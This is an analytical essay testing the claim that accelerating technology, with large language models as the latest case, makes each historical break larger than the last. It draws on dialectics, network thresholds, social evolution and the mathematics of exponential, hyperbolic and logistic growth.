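# The meta-break: whether accelerating technology makes each historical break larger than the last

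## What the claim says

The meta-break is the idea that accelerating technology makes each historical break larger than the last. The Australian essayist Guy Rundle put it forward in 2026 in Arena's *From Cyber-Meadow to Gaming Brains*, where he suggests that present-day artificial intelligence may mark "a break in the scale of historical breaks", meaning a change greater than the great changes before it. He relies on an argument about technology in general, much older than AI, that human powers keep growing and so history's turning points should come faster and go deeper each time.

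Arena is an Australian magazine of social criticism, and Rundle co-edits its quarterly. His essay is undated online, but it probably appeared in the special section on AI that Arena's *Issues* page lists for April 2026. He treats a 2024 essay as two years old, which fits that date.

### Earlier breaks and the measurement of growth

A historical break is a change after which a society's ways of living, producing or governing differ in kind from those before it. The usual examples are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The Neolithic Revolution was the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. It began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, which runs from the Levant to the Persian Gulf, and people in China, Mesoamerica, New Guinea and elsewhere later took up farming independently. The change was slow for a revolution, taking thousands of years even in the Fertile Crescent.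 But farming fed far more people on the same land, and its surpluses eventually supported cities and states. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain around 1760. By about 1840, coal, steam engines and factories had changed how the country made cloth and iron and how its people travelled, and industry was spreading to western Europe and North America.

Much of the argument about acceleration concerns growth rates. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given time, usually a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives a good estimate of it. An economy that grows by 0.1 per cent a year takes about 700 years to double, too slowly for anyone alive to notice. At 3 per cent it doubles in about 23 years, within a working life. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. In a series of doublings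 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), each term is larger than all the earlier ones together, which is why most of the growth seems to come at the end.

### The essay's case about language models

Rundle's example is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. He says the technology arrived partly by accident. Nvidia and other chipmakers had built video game processors that could carry out enormous numbers of operations in parallel, and developers then found that the same processors could run a predictive model of language.

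Rundle worries about how LLMs affect the way people relate to one another. Human beings, he argues, have always grown up mainly through face-to-face contact, and screens had already reduced it before LLMs appeared. An LLM goes further because it imitates a person's company with no person there. Lonely adolescents turn to chatbots for therapy or friendship, using the same kind of devices that helped make them lonely. Rundle sees something similar in scholarship, where researchers who once had to ask colleagues can now ask the machine, and collegiality becomes optional. He criticises schools, universities and hospitals for assuming that a more abstract kind of social connection, one that depends less on particular people being present to each other, can replace a less abstract kind without any loss.

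Arena's *What Does the ‘Social’ Mean Today?* describes the "abstracting of the social" as a recurrent theme at the magazine for decades. John Hinkson, whom Rundle cites, explains how it happens in Arena's *Watched Over by Machines of Blundering Guess*. He follows the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, for whom a self forms when a person takes in the views of the other members of a group and resolves the conflicts among them. Hinkson adds that this process needs other people who are tangible and who stay around long enough to become predictable. Print displaced some of this contact, and the mobile phone and social media displaced much more, but people using them were still communicating with other people. An LLM composes the reply itself, so Hinkson regards it as the first entirely autonomous element in the history of communication technology.

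Both men argue from social theory and offer no measurements. Rundle also relies on some claims that most clinicians would reject, such as that ADHD is a disorder of attachment rather than a neurological one. Still, the two essays together identify a possible change in kind: a medium that used to connect two people can now replace one of them.

### Five claims in four sentences

The passage on the meta-break comes late in this discussion and takes up only four sentences. It contains five claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

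1. Enough growth in a quantity produces a new quality.
2. Breaks come faster, at shorter and shorter intervals.
3. Breaks become larger. Rundle's words are "more comprehensive and powerful each time".
4. Most of the history of a period happens towards its end.
5. The present is a break in the scale of breaks.

Rundle holds these claims with varying confidence. He writes that LLMs and whatever follows them, together with the internet, "may" amount to a quantitative change that creates a qualitative one, and that the period "may" mark a meta-break. He wants readers to take both possibilities seriously. He says it "makes sense" that breaks should speed up and grow as human power expands. He calls the mathematics of history's crowding towards the end of a period "presumably exponential", but gives no curve, date or growth rate.

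He also leaves open what the growing quantity is. At various points in the Arena essay, quantity means computing speed (quadrillions of operations a second, now quintillions), the expansion of capital, or a way of thinking that values number over particular experience. Only computing speed comes with a unit, and it cannot have had anything to do with the adoption of farming. A claim about all of human history needs a quantity that has existed throughout it. Population, energy use and the stock of knowledge are the obvious candidates, but they may not all support the same conclusion.

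Exponential growth in human power also would not, by itself, make breaks more frequent or larger. Suppose society changes in kind whenever some measure of that power passes a threshold. If the thresholds lie at 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, exponential growth will cross them at shorter and shorter intervals, but if they lie at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the same growth will cross them at equal intervals. Even if the breaks did come faster, they might not be larger, since a society that changes more often might change less each time.

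### Two readings of "meta-break"

The phrase "a break in the scale of historical breaks" can be read in two ways. Suppose four successive breaks, measured fairly, have sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The last is the largest so far, but it is exactly as large as the pattern of the first three predicts. On the trend reading, it is a meta-break because it is larger than its predecessors as part of a rising trend. On the departure reading, it is not, because a meta-break must be larger than the trend predicts. A fourth break of size 50,000 would meet that condition, since it would be fifty times larger than predicted.

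On the trend reading, if each break is larger than the one before it, every break after the first is a meta-break. The Industrial Revolution would be one just as much as the LLM is, and a writer in Manchester in 1840 would have been equally justified in writing a passage like Rundle's about the steam engine. The present would differ from earlier meta-breaks only in being the most recent.

The departure reading still treats the present break as special, but without support from the general argument. A regular increase in the size of breaks is a reason to expect the next one to measure about 1,000, not 50,000. Expecting 50,000 requires evidence about the present break in particular, which the long record of acceleration cannot provide, even if that record is solid.

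Rundle's wording is ambiguous. He distinguishes an ordinary period from a "meta-period/epoch", which fits the departure reading because it suggests two ranks of break, one that divides periods and a higher one that divides epochs. But the reason he gives, the expansion of quantitative power throughout human history, supports at most the trend reading. He thinks that LLMs joined to other machines could far exceed the effect of the electro-mechanical machine and dwarf the computer revolution of the 1980s, but a break that followed the trend would do that too.

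Hinkson's account is harder to read as describing a departure, because he treats AI as the latest in a string of technologies that arose from the scientific revolution of the early twentieth century. He thinks the cultural shift he fears has been under way for at least three generations, and that AI is poised to add to it in a highly destructive way.

The choice of curve also affects what counts as a departure from the trend. If breaks of size 1 and 10 are followed by one of 100, the third is far above the 19 expected from growth by equal steps, but exactly what growth by equal ratios would produce. So if growth is exponential, as Rundle presumes, very large increases are normal and a true departure is harder to establish.

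### What evidence the claims would need

The claim that quantity becomes quality has a long philosophical history, above all in Hegel and Engels, and its usual example is water that warms gradually and then boils. To show that something similar happens in a society, one would have to name the quantity, locate the threshold, and rule out other causes that changed at the same time. In Rundle's case the quantity might be the share of a child's conversation that takes place with machines. If children did a little worse with every added hour, the harm would be serious, but it would be a change of degree. For his claim to hold, there must be a point beyond which children develop differently in kind, and someone must say in advance what would count as a different kind.

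Evidence that breaks come faster would be a dated list of breaks with shrinking gaps between them. Nearly 12,000 years separate the beginnings of farming from the beginnings of British industry, and about 260 years separate the beginnings of British industry from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. These gaps show acceleration only if the LLM is a historical break, which is the point in dispute. Without it, only one gap remains, and there is no other gap to compare it with. A longer list that included, say, writing, printing and electricity would help, provided its compiler chose the entries by a rule fixed beforehand. Otherwise the list will fill up with recent events simply because people remember them better and have more records of them.

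The size of a break is harder to measure than its date. Rundle's two adjectives describe different kinds of size: a comprehensive break affects many people and many parts of life, while a powerful one greatly changes whatever it affects. A break could be comprehensive without being very powerful, or the reverse. One might compare growth rates before and after each break, energy use per person, or the share of people whose daily work changed, but the same measure has to work for farming, steam and software.

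Hinkson relays a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that AI is the most important development in 500 years, perhaps the biggest since the printing press or even since writing. Taken literally, such remarks count against the claim that each break is larger than the last, though people usually take them as support for it. If the claim were true, the newest break would always be the largest ever, and the natural comparison would be with the one just before it. Skipping past electricity and the steam engine to the printing press implies that those later breaks were smaller than printing, so sizes fell before they rose.

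The claim that most of a period's history falls near its end depends on the unit used to measure history. If the unit is the notable event, and the number of notable events per century doubles every century, then about half of all the events in a long period will fall in its last hundred years. Counting years of human life lived would also weight recent centuries heavily, because the population has grown so much, but it would do so even if there had been no historical break. The claim also depends on when the period starts and ends, and people generally learn when a period ended only some time afterwards. The claim is therefore testable for the age of farming but much less so for the present period.

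Whether the present is a meta-break depends on the size of the current change. On the departure reading, it also depends on earlier breaks showing a trend firm enough to yield a prediction. The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions alone cannot establish such a trend, since any number of curves pass through two points. The size of the current change may also not be visible yet. In 1765, five years into the Industrial Revolution by the usual dating, James Watt's first commercial steam engines were still more than a decade away, and an observer would have had little to measure. Rundle makes a similar allowance in the economic part of his case, where he thinks LLMs would bring a true material transformation only if they are combined with a breakthrough in robotics.

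## How a change of amount becomes a change of kind

In the early nineteenth century, the German philosopher Hegel argued in *Science of Logic* that enough change in an amount produces a change in kind. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels applied the idea to economics and history, and scientists later found cases they could calculate or measure. Rundle's argument depends on this idea, since a machine that only did more of what earlier machines did would not be a historical break.

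### Water and the nodal line

Hegel uses the word "measure" for the unity of quality and quantity. A thing stays the kind of thing it is only while certain amounts stay within certain bounds. His best-known example is water, which, as Hibben (1902) explains in *Hegel's Logic*, stays liquid over a wide range of temperatures but turns into vapour or ice at either end of the range. The new state then has its own range. Hegel describes the scale as a "nodal line", in which stretches where only the amount changes alternate with points, or nodes, where one quality replaces another.

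He insists that only the amount changes gradually and that the transition between qualities at a node is "a leap", though people like to explain such a change by imagining that it happened little by little. *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997) quotes his remark that "Water in cooling does not become hard little by little".

Hegel presents all this as a result of logic, which would make it true of everything. The British philosopher McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, objected that Hegel assumes the idea of measure without giving the argument the step requires. If McTaggart is right, the strength of the general claim depends entirely on the cases that support it.

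Even water can change from liquid to gas with or without a leap, depending on the conditions and on which quantity one plots. At normal atmospheric pressure, water stops getting hotter when it reaches 100°C, and boiling it all away takes more than five times as much heat as warming it from 0°C to 100°C. The share that has become steam therefore leaps at 100°C on a graph against temperature, but climbs steadily from zero to all of it on a graph against the heat added during boiling. Above about 218 times normal atmospheric pressure, water has no boiling point, and as it warms it thins out continuously from something like a liquid into something like a gas.

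### Capital, labour and cavalry

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx applies the idea to money, arguing that a sum can become capital only if it is large enough for its owner to live and expand the business on what hired workers produce beyond their own keep. Suppose a labourer needs eight hours' work a day to cover his keep but works twelve, so his employer gains four hours. With two such labourers, the employer gains eight hours, just enough to live as a labourer does. To live twice as well and reinvest an equal amount, he needs 32 hours, which takes eight labourers. An owner with fewer, who works alongside his men, is only a "small master", a hybrid of capitalist and labourer. Marx concludes that this bears out Hegel's law that "merely quantitative differences beyond a certain point pass into qualitative changes".

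In this example, though, the employer's gain rises by the same four hours with every man he hires, including the eighth. The number eight comes from the definition of a capitalist. If a capitalist had to live three times as well as a labourer and still reinvest half his gains, he would need twelve men. Marx does have some historical evidence that people at the time saw a real difference, since he says the medieval guilds limited how many labourers a master could employ to stop masters from becoming capitalists. But that shows only that the guilds expected a change somewhere above their limit, and Marx's category of small masters suggests that the change was gradual.

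Two chapters later Marx gives a better example. At first, the difference between a workshop with more workers and one with fewer is "purely quantitative". But when many people lift a heavy weight together, their co-operation creates "a new power" that none of them had alone. If a stone takes ten people to lift, nine cannot lift it at all. Anyone who knew the weight of the stone and the strength of the workers could calculate this threshold beforehand. Some benefits of co-operation have no such threshold. Marx also describes a dozen masons who stand in a row and pass stones up a ladder faster than they could carry them separately, but eleven would do nearly as well.

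In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels defended Marx against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, who had mocked the "confused, hazy Hegelian notion" that quantity changes into quality. Engels replied that there are hundreds of examples in nature and society. One of his examples is the family of fatty acids, in which each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. Formic acid boils at 100°C, acetic acid at 118°C and propionic acid at 140°C. The acids fit Hegel's account poorly, because it requires a range in which the amount can vary without changing the quality, whereas here every addition makes a new substance.

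Engels's last example comes from Napoleon, who compared his disciplined but clumsy cavalry with the Mamelukes, the superb but undisciplined horsemen he fought in Egypt. He said that two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and a hundred Mamelukes were equal to a hundred Frenchmen. Three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes, and a thousand Frenchmen always beat fifteen hundred. Engels infers that discipline makes a difference only above a certain number of men.

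Napoleon's figures are a general's impressions, but even taken at face value they describe a gradual change. One Mameluke is worth more than one and a half Frenchmen in the smallest fight, exactly one in a fight of a hundred a side, and less than two-thirds of one in the largest. The winner changes abruptly, though, because a battle usually has only one. Many apparent thresholds in history may arise in the same way, when a steady shift in strength eventually changes the result of an election, a war or a competition between two technologies.

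Engels also corrects Dühring's claim that Marx thought a large enough sum becomes capital because quantity turns into quality. Engels says Marx first showed on economic grounds that capital requires a minimum sum, and then remarked that this confirms Hegel's law. But if each case has to be proved on its own evidence first, the law gives no reason to expect a change of kind in a case that is still open. Whether LLMs amount to such a change is still open, so Rundle cannot use the law to settle it.

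A second limit appears in Engels's general statement of the law in *Dialectics of Nature*, where he writes that qualitative changes in nature can occur only by adding or subtracting matter or energy. This makes a change of amount necessary for a change of kind, but Rundle needs it to be sufficient, so that enough growth will bring a new quality. It is not always sufficient, since a gold bar can double in size many times and remain a gold bar.

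### New properties in large collections

The physicist Philip Anderson made a related argument about matter in "More Is Different", a 1972 article in *Science*. He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything made of atoms, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the behaviour of large collections of atoms from those laws. He argued that new properties appear at each new scale, and that scientists need new laws and concepts to describe them. On this view, chemistry is more than applied particle physics, and psychology is more than applied biology.

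One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so over any ordinary stretch of time the molecule has no fixed orientation. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip much more slowly. A sugar molecule, with dozens of atoms, effectively never flips into its mirror image, so it keeps the left- or right-handed form in which a living cell made it. Fixed handedness is a new property of the larger molecule, one that the same quantum laws rule out in ammonia.

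Anderson ended by citing Marx's remark on quantity and quality, and his article gives it a scientific footing. But molecules flip gradually more slowly as they get heavier, and no single extra atom makes the difference. Anderson knew that perfectly sharp transitions exist only in an ideal collection with infinitely many parts, and that in a real one they are at best very steep. His "more" refers to how many parts a thing has, rather than to growth over time. New laws at larger scales are therefore compatible with any history, including one with no acceleration.

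### A threshold that can be calculated

Random networks show how a smooth increase can produce a sudden change. Take a very large population and link pairs of people at random, so that each person has c links on average. Two people belong to the same group if a chain of links, of any length, joins them. Let S be the share of the population in the largest group. Around 1960, the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out how S depends on c.

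The reasoning is short. A person is outside the largest group only if none of his or her links leads into it. Since each person has c links on average, and a share S of the population is inside, each person has on average cS links that lead in. When links fall at random, the chance of having none where the average is cS is exp(−cS). The share outside is therefore 1 − S = exp(−cS), or

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

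When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. The largest group may still contain many people, but it is a negligible share of a very large population. When c is above 1, a second solution appears, and this one describes the network. S is about 18% when c is 1.1, 58% when c is 1.5 and 80% when c is 2.

To see why the change comes at 1, suppose one person starts a rumour and everyone who hears it passes it along every link. At c = 0.9 the rumour reaches an average of 0.9 people in the first round, 0.81 in the second and 0.73 in the third. The rounds keep shrinking, and the total, including the person who started it, averages ten people. At c = 1.1 each round is larger on average than the one before, and unless the rumour dies out early, it keeps growing until it begins to run out of people who have not heard it.

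In a population of a million, raising the average number of links per person from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the total from 450,000 links to 550,000, while the largest connected group grows from roughly a thousand people to about 176,000. None of the 100,000 new links is special or would seem unusual to anyone in the network. The result can still reasonably be called a change of kind, because at 0.9, below the threshold, a rumour reaches about ten people on average whether the population is a million or a billion, but at 1.1 it can reach a fixed share of everyone.

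The change is still gentler than Hegel's leap, because S climbs steeply from zero at c = 1, by about two percentage points for each extra 0.01 in c, rather than jumping straight to 18%. In a village of a hundred people, even the starting point is blurred, because networks differ by chance from village to village. Friends of friends also tend to know each other, which would put a real society's threshold at some other value. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a network explanation of this general type for the arrival of farming.

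### Population and social structure

In *The transition from quantity to quality*, the anthropologist Carneiro (2000) argues that thresholds of this kind help explain how societies evolve. He proposes that when a growing quantity, usually population, reaches a certain threshold, the structure of the society changes in kind. He calls this a neglected causal mechanism.

In a 1967 study, Carneiro ranked 46 single-community societies by population and by social complexity, following up earlier work in which the two were clearly correlated. That correlation does not show that population causes complexity, since a rich food supply could increase both. It also does not show a threshold, because complexity could rise steadily with population rather than jump at a particular size.

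The buffalo-hunting tribes of the North American Plains allow a closer comparison, because their numbers changed with the seasons. In winter they lived in small scattered bands with little formal authority. In summer the bands camped together, often with a council in charge and warrior societies to police the hunt. These were the same people, so cultural differences cannot explain the contrast. But the work changed along with the numbers. One impatient rider could scatter the herd and ruin a communal hunt, so the hunt needed policing whatever the size of the camp. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of larger numbers from the effect of different work.

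A threshold theory also needs a reason why size matters, and Dunbar (2022), in *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, points to conflict. He cites observations of the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. Serious disputes broke out once every three or four months at small waterholes, where 30 to 50 people camped, and once every two or three weeks at large ones, where 100 to 150 camped. Using the midpoints of these ranges, about three times as many people had about six times as many disputes. The number of pairs who could quarrel grows even faster, from 780 among 40 people to 7,750 among 125.

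Hunter-gatherers can deal with this by moving to another camp. Moving is harder for farmers with fields and houses, so a growing village must either split or find some way to keep the peace. In the model in *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states*, an independent village that grows beyond 150 people will either split or develop a hierarchy. This claim is much better than Hegel's because a stable village of 400 with no hierarchy would count against it.

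Dunbar tested the conflict explanation on several small samples of societies, using homicide as an index of stress. The frequency of homicide rose linearly with the size of the living group among hunter-gatherers, but seemed to stay under a ceiling among settled cultivators. The ceiling was associated with institutions that help people live together, such as recognised leaders, men's clubs, feasts and rules about marriage. So the stress rises smoothly, as c does in the network, and the change of kind is in how people respond to it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the largest sample has 31 societies and most of the figures mix murders within a community with deaths in war.

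The thresholds also vary widely. Besides the model's 150, Dunbar cites an estimate that crowding becomes hard to bear at about 127 people, with an upper limit of 158. He mentions archaeological signs that elites and formal ritual appeared once communities passed about 500. He also cites an anthropologist who learned that Siuai villages on Bougainville Island in Melanesia had to split once they exceeded nine households, mainly because of quarrels. These figures don't necessarily all conflict, since some describe different changes. But with so many thresholds, almost any large village will have recently passed one, so a test has to specify in advance which change should occur at which size.

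*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) looked for thresholds in larger societies using Seshat, a database of historical societies from the Neolithic to about 500 years ago. It found that societies typically grew first mainly in population and territory, then mainly in their use of writing, texts and money, and then mainly in size again. The paper suggests that a society can grow only so far before it needs better ways to handle information, and that it can resume growing once it has them.

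This mechanism is plausible, but Shin and colleagues found both turning points by looking at the data, so the same data cannot also confirm them. The turning points lie on a composite scale built from nine features of a society and do not correspond to a specific population size. The pattern is also much weaker in the Americas, where some large societies had no writing. The societies fell into two clusters that looked like stable stages of development, but the researchers traced the clustering to an artefact of how the database samples history.

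### Testing a threshold claim

These cases suggest three requirements for a claim that more of something has produced, or will produce, a new kind of thing. The quantity must be specified in countable units. The threshold must be set before anyone looks at the outcome. The new property must be measurable independently of the quantity, since otherwise "large enough to be different in kind" may just mean "large". The random network meets all three. Its quantity is average links per person, its threshold is 1, and one can measure how far a rumour spreads without counting links. Marx's stone also meets them, but his capitalist fails the third, because only the definition makes the eighth labourer a threshold.

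Critics object that the general law of quantity and quality meets none of them. Karl Popper made the broader version of this complaint in his 1940 essay "What Is Dialectic?". He mainly targeted the scheme of thesis, antithesis and synthesis, which he thought so loose that its supporters could fit it to any development. The law of quantity and quality is open to the same charge. A change of kind seems to confirm the law, but if a quantity grows and no such change follows, a defender can reply that it has not grown enough yet. No observation could count against the law, so it gives no guidance about what to expect.

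Sympathetic writers concede part of this. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development*, a 2020 article that draws on Hegel, gives three examples: trees that become a forest, a raindrop that swells until it falls from a leaf, and government regulation of land that increases until it is too much. It grants that in the last case the decisive moment is hard to predict. Physicists can calculate how large a drop can hang from a given surface, because they know how surface tension holds it up and gravity pulls it down. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the other two examples, and people could reasonably settle by convention how many trees make a forest.

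The best reply to Popper is that particular mechanisms can supply what the general law lacks. Engels wrote that the changes happen "in a manner exactly fixed for each individual case", which implies that someone must work out each case separately. Network theory, surface tension and the village model each supply a mechanism, and two of them give exact answers. The reply works, but it leaves the general law with very little use. The law may prompt a researcher to look for a threshold, but it cannot show that one exists.

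The requirements are hard to meet in social science even where there is a mechanism. Carneiro compared social evolution to a pot on the stove, with population pressure as the heat. *Two Metaphors and a Myth*, a critique of his theory that such pressure drives societies to conquest, points out that the pressure may be undetectable. Archaeologists can estimate a village's population from its area and number of houses, but they have no similar way to tell how hard-pressed its people were. Choosing how to measure the new property also causes problems, and this choice is central to the dispute over whether LLMs acquire abilities suddenly as they grow.

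### What happens at the next threshold

Even a threshold claim that passes every test explains only one break. It doesn't show whether another will follow or, if one does, whether it will be larger or smaller.

As links continue to accumulate, the random network reaches a second threshold, where everyone belongs to a single group. In a population of a million, this happens at about 14 links per person. It makes almost no practical difference, because the largest group has long contained nearly everyone and only a handful of people are left to join it. The first threshold mattered far more because it turned scattered small groups into a society in which news could travel.

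By contrast, when ice is warmed until it melts and then boils, the second break is much larger than the first. Ice shrinks by about 8% when it melts, while water expands about 1,600-fold when it boils at normal pressure. Boiling also takes nearly seven times as much heat as melting. If the steam then cools, it passes the same two thresholds in reverse order, so the second break is the smaller one.

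So there is no general rule that later breaks are larger. Hegel says that his alternation of ranges and nodes continues to infinity, but he gives no formula for where the nodes fall or how much changes at each. When discussing the densities of different substances, he hoped that science would one day find a rule for such a series, but admitted that this was still a long way off. Rundle's claim that breaks grow more comprehensive and powerful each time depends on a similar rule for human history. Henry Adams, the American historian who borrowed the idea of phase change from chemistry, was one of the first to propose one.

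## What the mathematics of acceleration implies

Any rule for how historical breaks speed up or grow describes a curve, and Rundle assumes the curve is exponential. Hyperbolic and logistic curves can look much like an exponential for a long time but end very differently.

### Why recent history always looks crowded

Suppose notable events arrive at a rate of r·exp(kt) per year in year t, so that the rate grows exponentially. Adding up all the events from the distant past to the present year T gives (r/k)·exp(kT). Leaving out the last τ years gives (r/k)·exp(k(T − τ)), which is smaller by a factor of exp(−kτ). The share of all events so far that fall in the last τ years is therefore

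share = 1 − exp(−kτ).

This result does not depend on the present date T. If the rate of events doubles every century, the latest century contains half of all events so far and the latest two contain three-quarters, whether the period ends in 1500 or 2026. Rundle is right that exponential growth crowds history towards the end of a period, but the crowding is the same whichever end date one chooses, so it does not single out any date as a break.

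The historian of science Derek Price reported in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) that the numbers of scientific papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, making science almost a million times larger. In a 1963 passage reproduced on the website Today in Science History, he estimated that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive then. The formula gives a matching figure of seven-eighths if the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting out, and it would have given the same figure in 1800. Price saw that such steady growth could not explain why science had recently changed from small laboratories to vast projects, since it made no period more likely to be a turning point than any other.

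### Growth that speeds itself up

One equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b).

Y is the growing quantity, and dY/dt is how much it grows per year. Dividing dY/dt by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b, so b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on Y.

When b is 0, Y grows exponentially at the constant rate a, so Y = Y0·exp(at), where Y0 is the starting value. If Y0 is 1 and a is 0.01, Y grows by about 1% a year and doubles every 69 years. It reaches 2.7 after a century and about 22,000 after a thousand years, but it remains finite at every date.

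When b is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and the solution is

Y = (Y0^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b).

The bracket reaches zero after 1/(a·b·Y0^b) years. At that date, called the finite-time singularity, the formula gives an infinite value. With Y0 = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 1, Y = 100/(100 − t). Y doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

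Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that even very weak feedback produces a singularity, as long as b is positive. If b is 0.1 in the example above, the first doubling takes 67 years and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before. The singularity comes after 1,000 years instead of 100.

People often call hyperbolic growth exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil for describing the acceleration of evolution and technology as exponential when his own data fit a hyperbola. On a graph where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, exponential growth appears as a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. Johansen and Sornette found this upward bend in world population from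 the year 0 to 1970.

Under hyperbolic growth, recent events make up a growing share of all events so far. If the total by year t is Y = 100/(100 − t), the previous ten years contain 17% of all events as of year 50 and half as of year 90. This share rises smoothly, and the only special date in the formula is the singularity in year 100.

### Why real growth leaves the curve

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since the time of Christ and found a singularity, where the curve becomes infinite, on Friday 13 November 2026. If population had followed a hyperbola with b = 1 and the same singularity from its 1960 level of 3 billion, it would have reached 6 billion around 1993, 12 billion around 2010 and 100 billion by the end of 2024. It actually reached 6 billion in 1999 and is now a little over 8 billion.

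A population cannot become infinite, and growth has to leave the curve well before the curve reaches infinity. On a hyperbola of this type, each doubling takes half of the time remaining. In May 2025, with 18 months to go, the population would have had to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. In the equation, every addition starts contributing to growth at once, but real growth always involves delays such as pregnancy.

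*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) shows that the singularity disappears when growth happens in steps. Suppose Y follows the earlier rule with b = 1 but is updated only once a year. In year 100, when the smooth formula gives infinity, Y is only about 30. It passes 400 five years later and keeps accelerating, but it is finite in every year. The steps therefore remove the infinity without making endless growth any more plausible. Real growth stops when something runs short, such as land, energy or time, and the equation contains no such limit.

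Researchers disagree about what the singularity date means. Johansen and Sornette regard it as an idealisation that signals an abrupt change of regime. They put the date at 2052, give or take ten years, and think the transition has probably begun because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970. Bellina and colleagues reply that a model without limiting factors cannot predict when those factors will take effect, so the date has practically nothing to do with any slowdown.

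Bellina and colleagues have the stronger argument. Growth must leave the hyperbolic curve before the singularity, but it can do so at any earlier time, and Johansen and Sornette themselves estimate that population growth started to slow about 80 years before the singularity. Growth that stays finite must also end up below the hyperbola, so the only departure the mathematics guarantees is a slowdown. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calls the prediction of infinity a "strange corollary" of treating faster-than-exponential growth as a good model of history. That prediction does not support the idea that a larger kind of break is due.

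The predicted dates are also unreliable. Bellina and colleagues repeat an example from the 1960 paper, in which Charlemagne, using population data up to the year 800, would have expected the singularity in 300 years, while Napoleon would have expected it in 30. Johansen and Sornette got 2078 from a simple fit to population data, and 2052 only after adding oscillations to the curve.

### Growth with a ceiling

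A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. Its equation is

dY/dt = cY(K − Y),

so the growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. While Y is very small, the rate is close to cK, and growth is nearly exponential.

Let E be the matching exponential, the path that growth would follow if the rate stayed at cK. The solution of the equation is Y = KE/(K + E), and rearranging it gives

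1 − Y/E = Y/K.

The left side is the proportion by which the logistic curve falls short of the exponential, and the right side is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. With a ceiling of 1,000, the exponential has reached 111 when the logistic curve is at 100, a shortfall of only 10%. When the logistic curve is at 500, the exponential has reached 1,000, and when it is at 900, the exponential has reached 9,000. We therefore can't tell the two curves apart from early data unless the data are very accurate. Estimating the ceiling from early data is even harder, since at a quantity of 10 the shortfall is 1% if the ceiling is 1,000 and 0.1% if it is 10,000.

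The ceiling can also take effect quickly. Price calculated that growth goes from free to saturated in about three doubling times, however high the ceiling is. The equation gives a similar figure, 3.2 doubling times, if the passage is measured from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it. For science that would be 30 to 45 years, after almost three centuries of steady growth. Price was sure that science had a ceiling, because another hundredfold increase, which would take less than a century at his doubling times, would leave more scientists than people.

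Johansen and Sornette obtain hyperbolic growth from this same equation by letting the ceiling, K, rise as the population, Y, grows. If K rises faster than in proportion to Y, the gap between them keeps widening and growth accelerates. This result holds because the growth rate depends on the absolute size of the gap. If the rate depended instead on the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, a rising ceiling would give growth no faster than exponential.

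A ceiling also changes when most events happen. If the cumulative number of events follows a logistic curve, events are most frequent at the midpoint and become rarer afterwards, so most of them happen around the middle of the period. Rundle's claim that most happen towards the end holds only if something cuts the period short while growth is still fast.

### Faster breaks and larger breaks

A rising rate of breaks does not determine how large each one is, because the total amount of change in a century is the number of breaks multiplied by their average size. If the number doubles, the average size stays the same when the total also doubles, and halves when the total does not change.

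Price noticed a similar gap between number and importance in science. He estimated that half of the literature is written by a core group whose size is roughly the square root of the total number of authors. By that rule, when a country goes from 10,000 scientists to a million, this core grows only from 100 to 1,000. By analogy with how people perceive the strength of a stimulus, he also conjectured that the importance of a field's core literature grows with the logarithm of the number of authors or journals. If so, exponential growth in numbers produces only linear growth in importance.

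In Rundle's account, breaks become both faster and larger, but exponential growth limits how far they can do both. Suppose human power doubles every century and a break occurs each time it crosses a threshold. The table shows three ways of spacing the thresholds.

| Power at each break | Years between breaks | Power added | Power multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 58, 42 | 10, 10, 10 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 |
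| 10, 40, 90, 160 | 200, 117, 83 | 30, 50, 70 | 4, 2.25, 1.78 |
| 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 332, 332, 332 | 90, 900, 9,000 | 10, 10, 10 |

If power grows exponentially and breaks occur when it reaches 10, 40, 90 and 160, the breaks come faster and each adds more power than the last. But power also grows by a smaller factor from each break to the next. This is true of any thresholds that make the breaks come faster, because at a constant growth rate a shorter interval always means a smaller factor. Exponential growth therefore cannot make breaks both faster and larger if that factor is the measure of their size.

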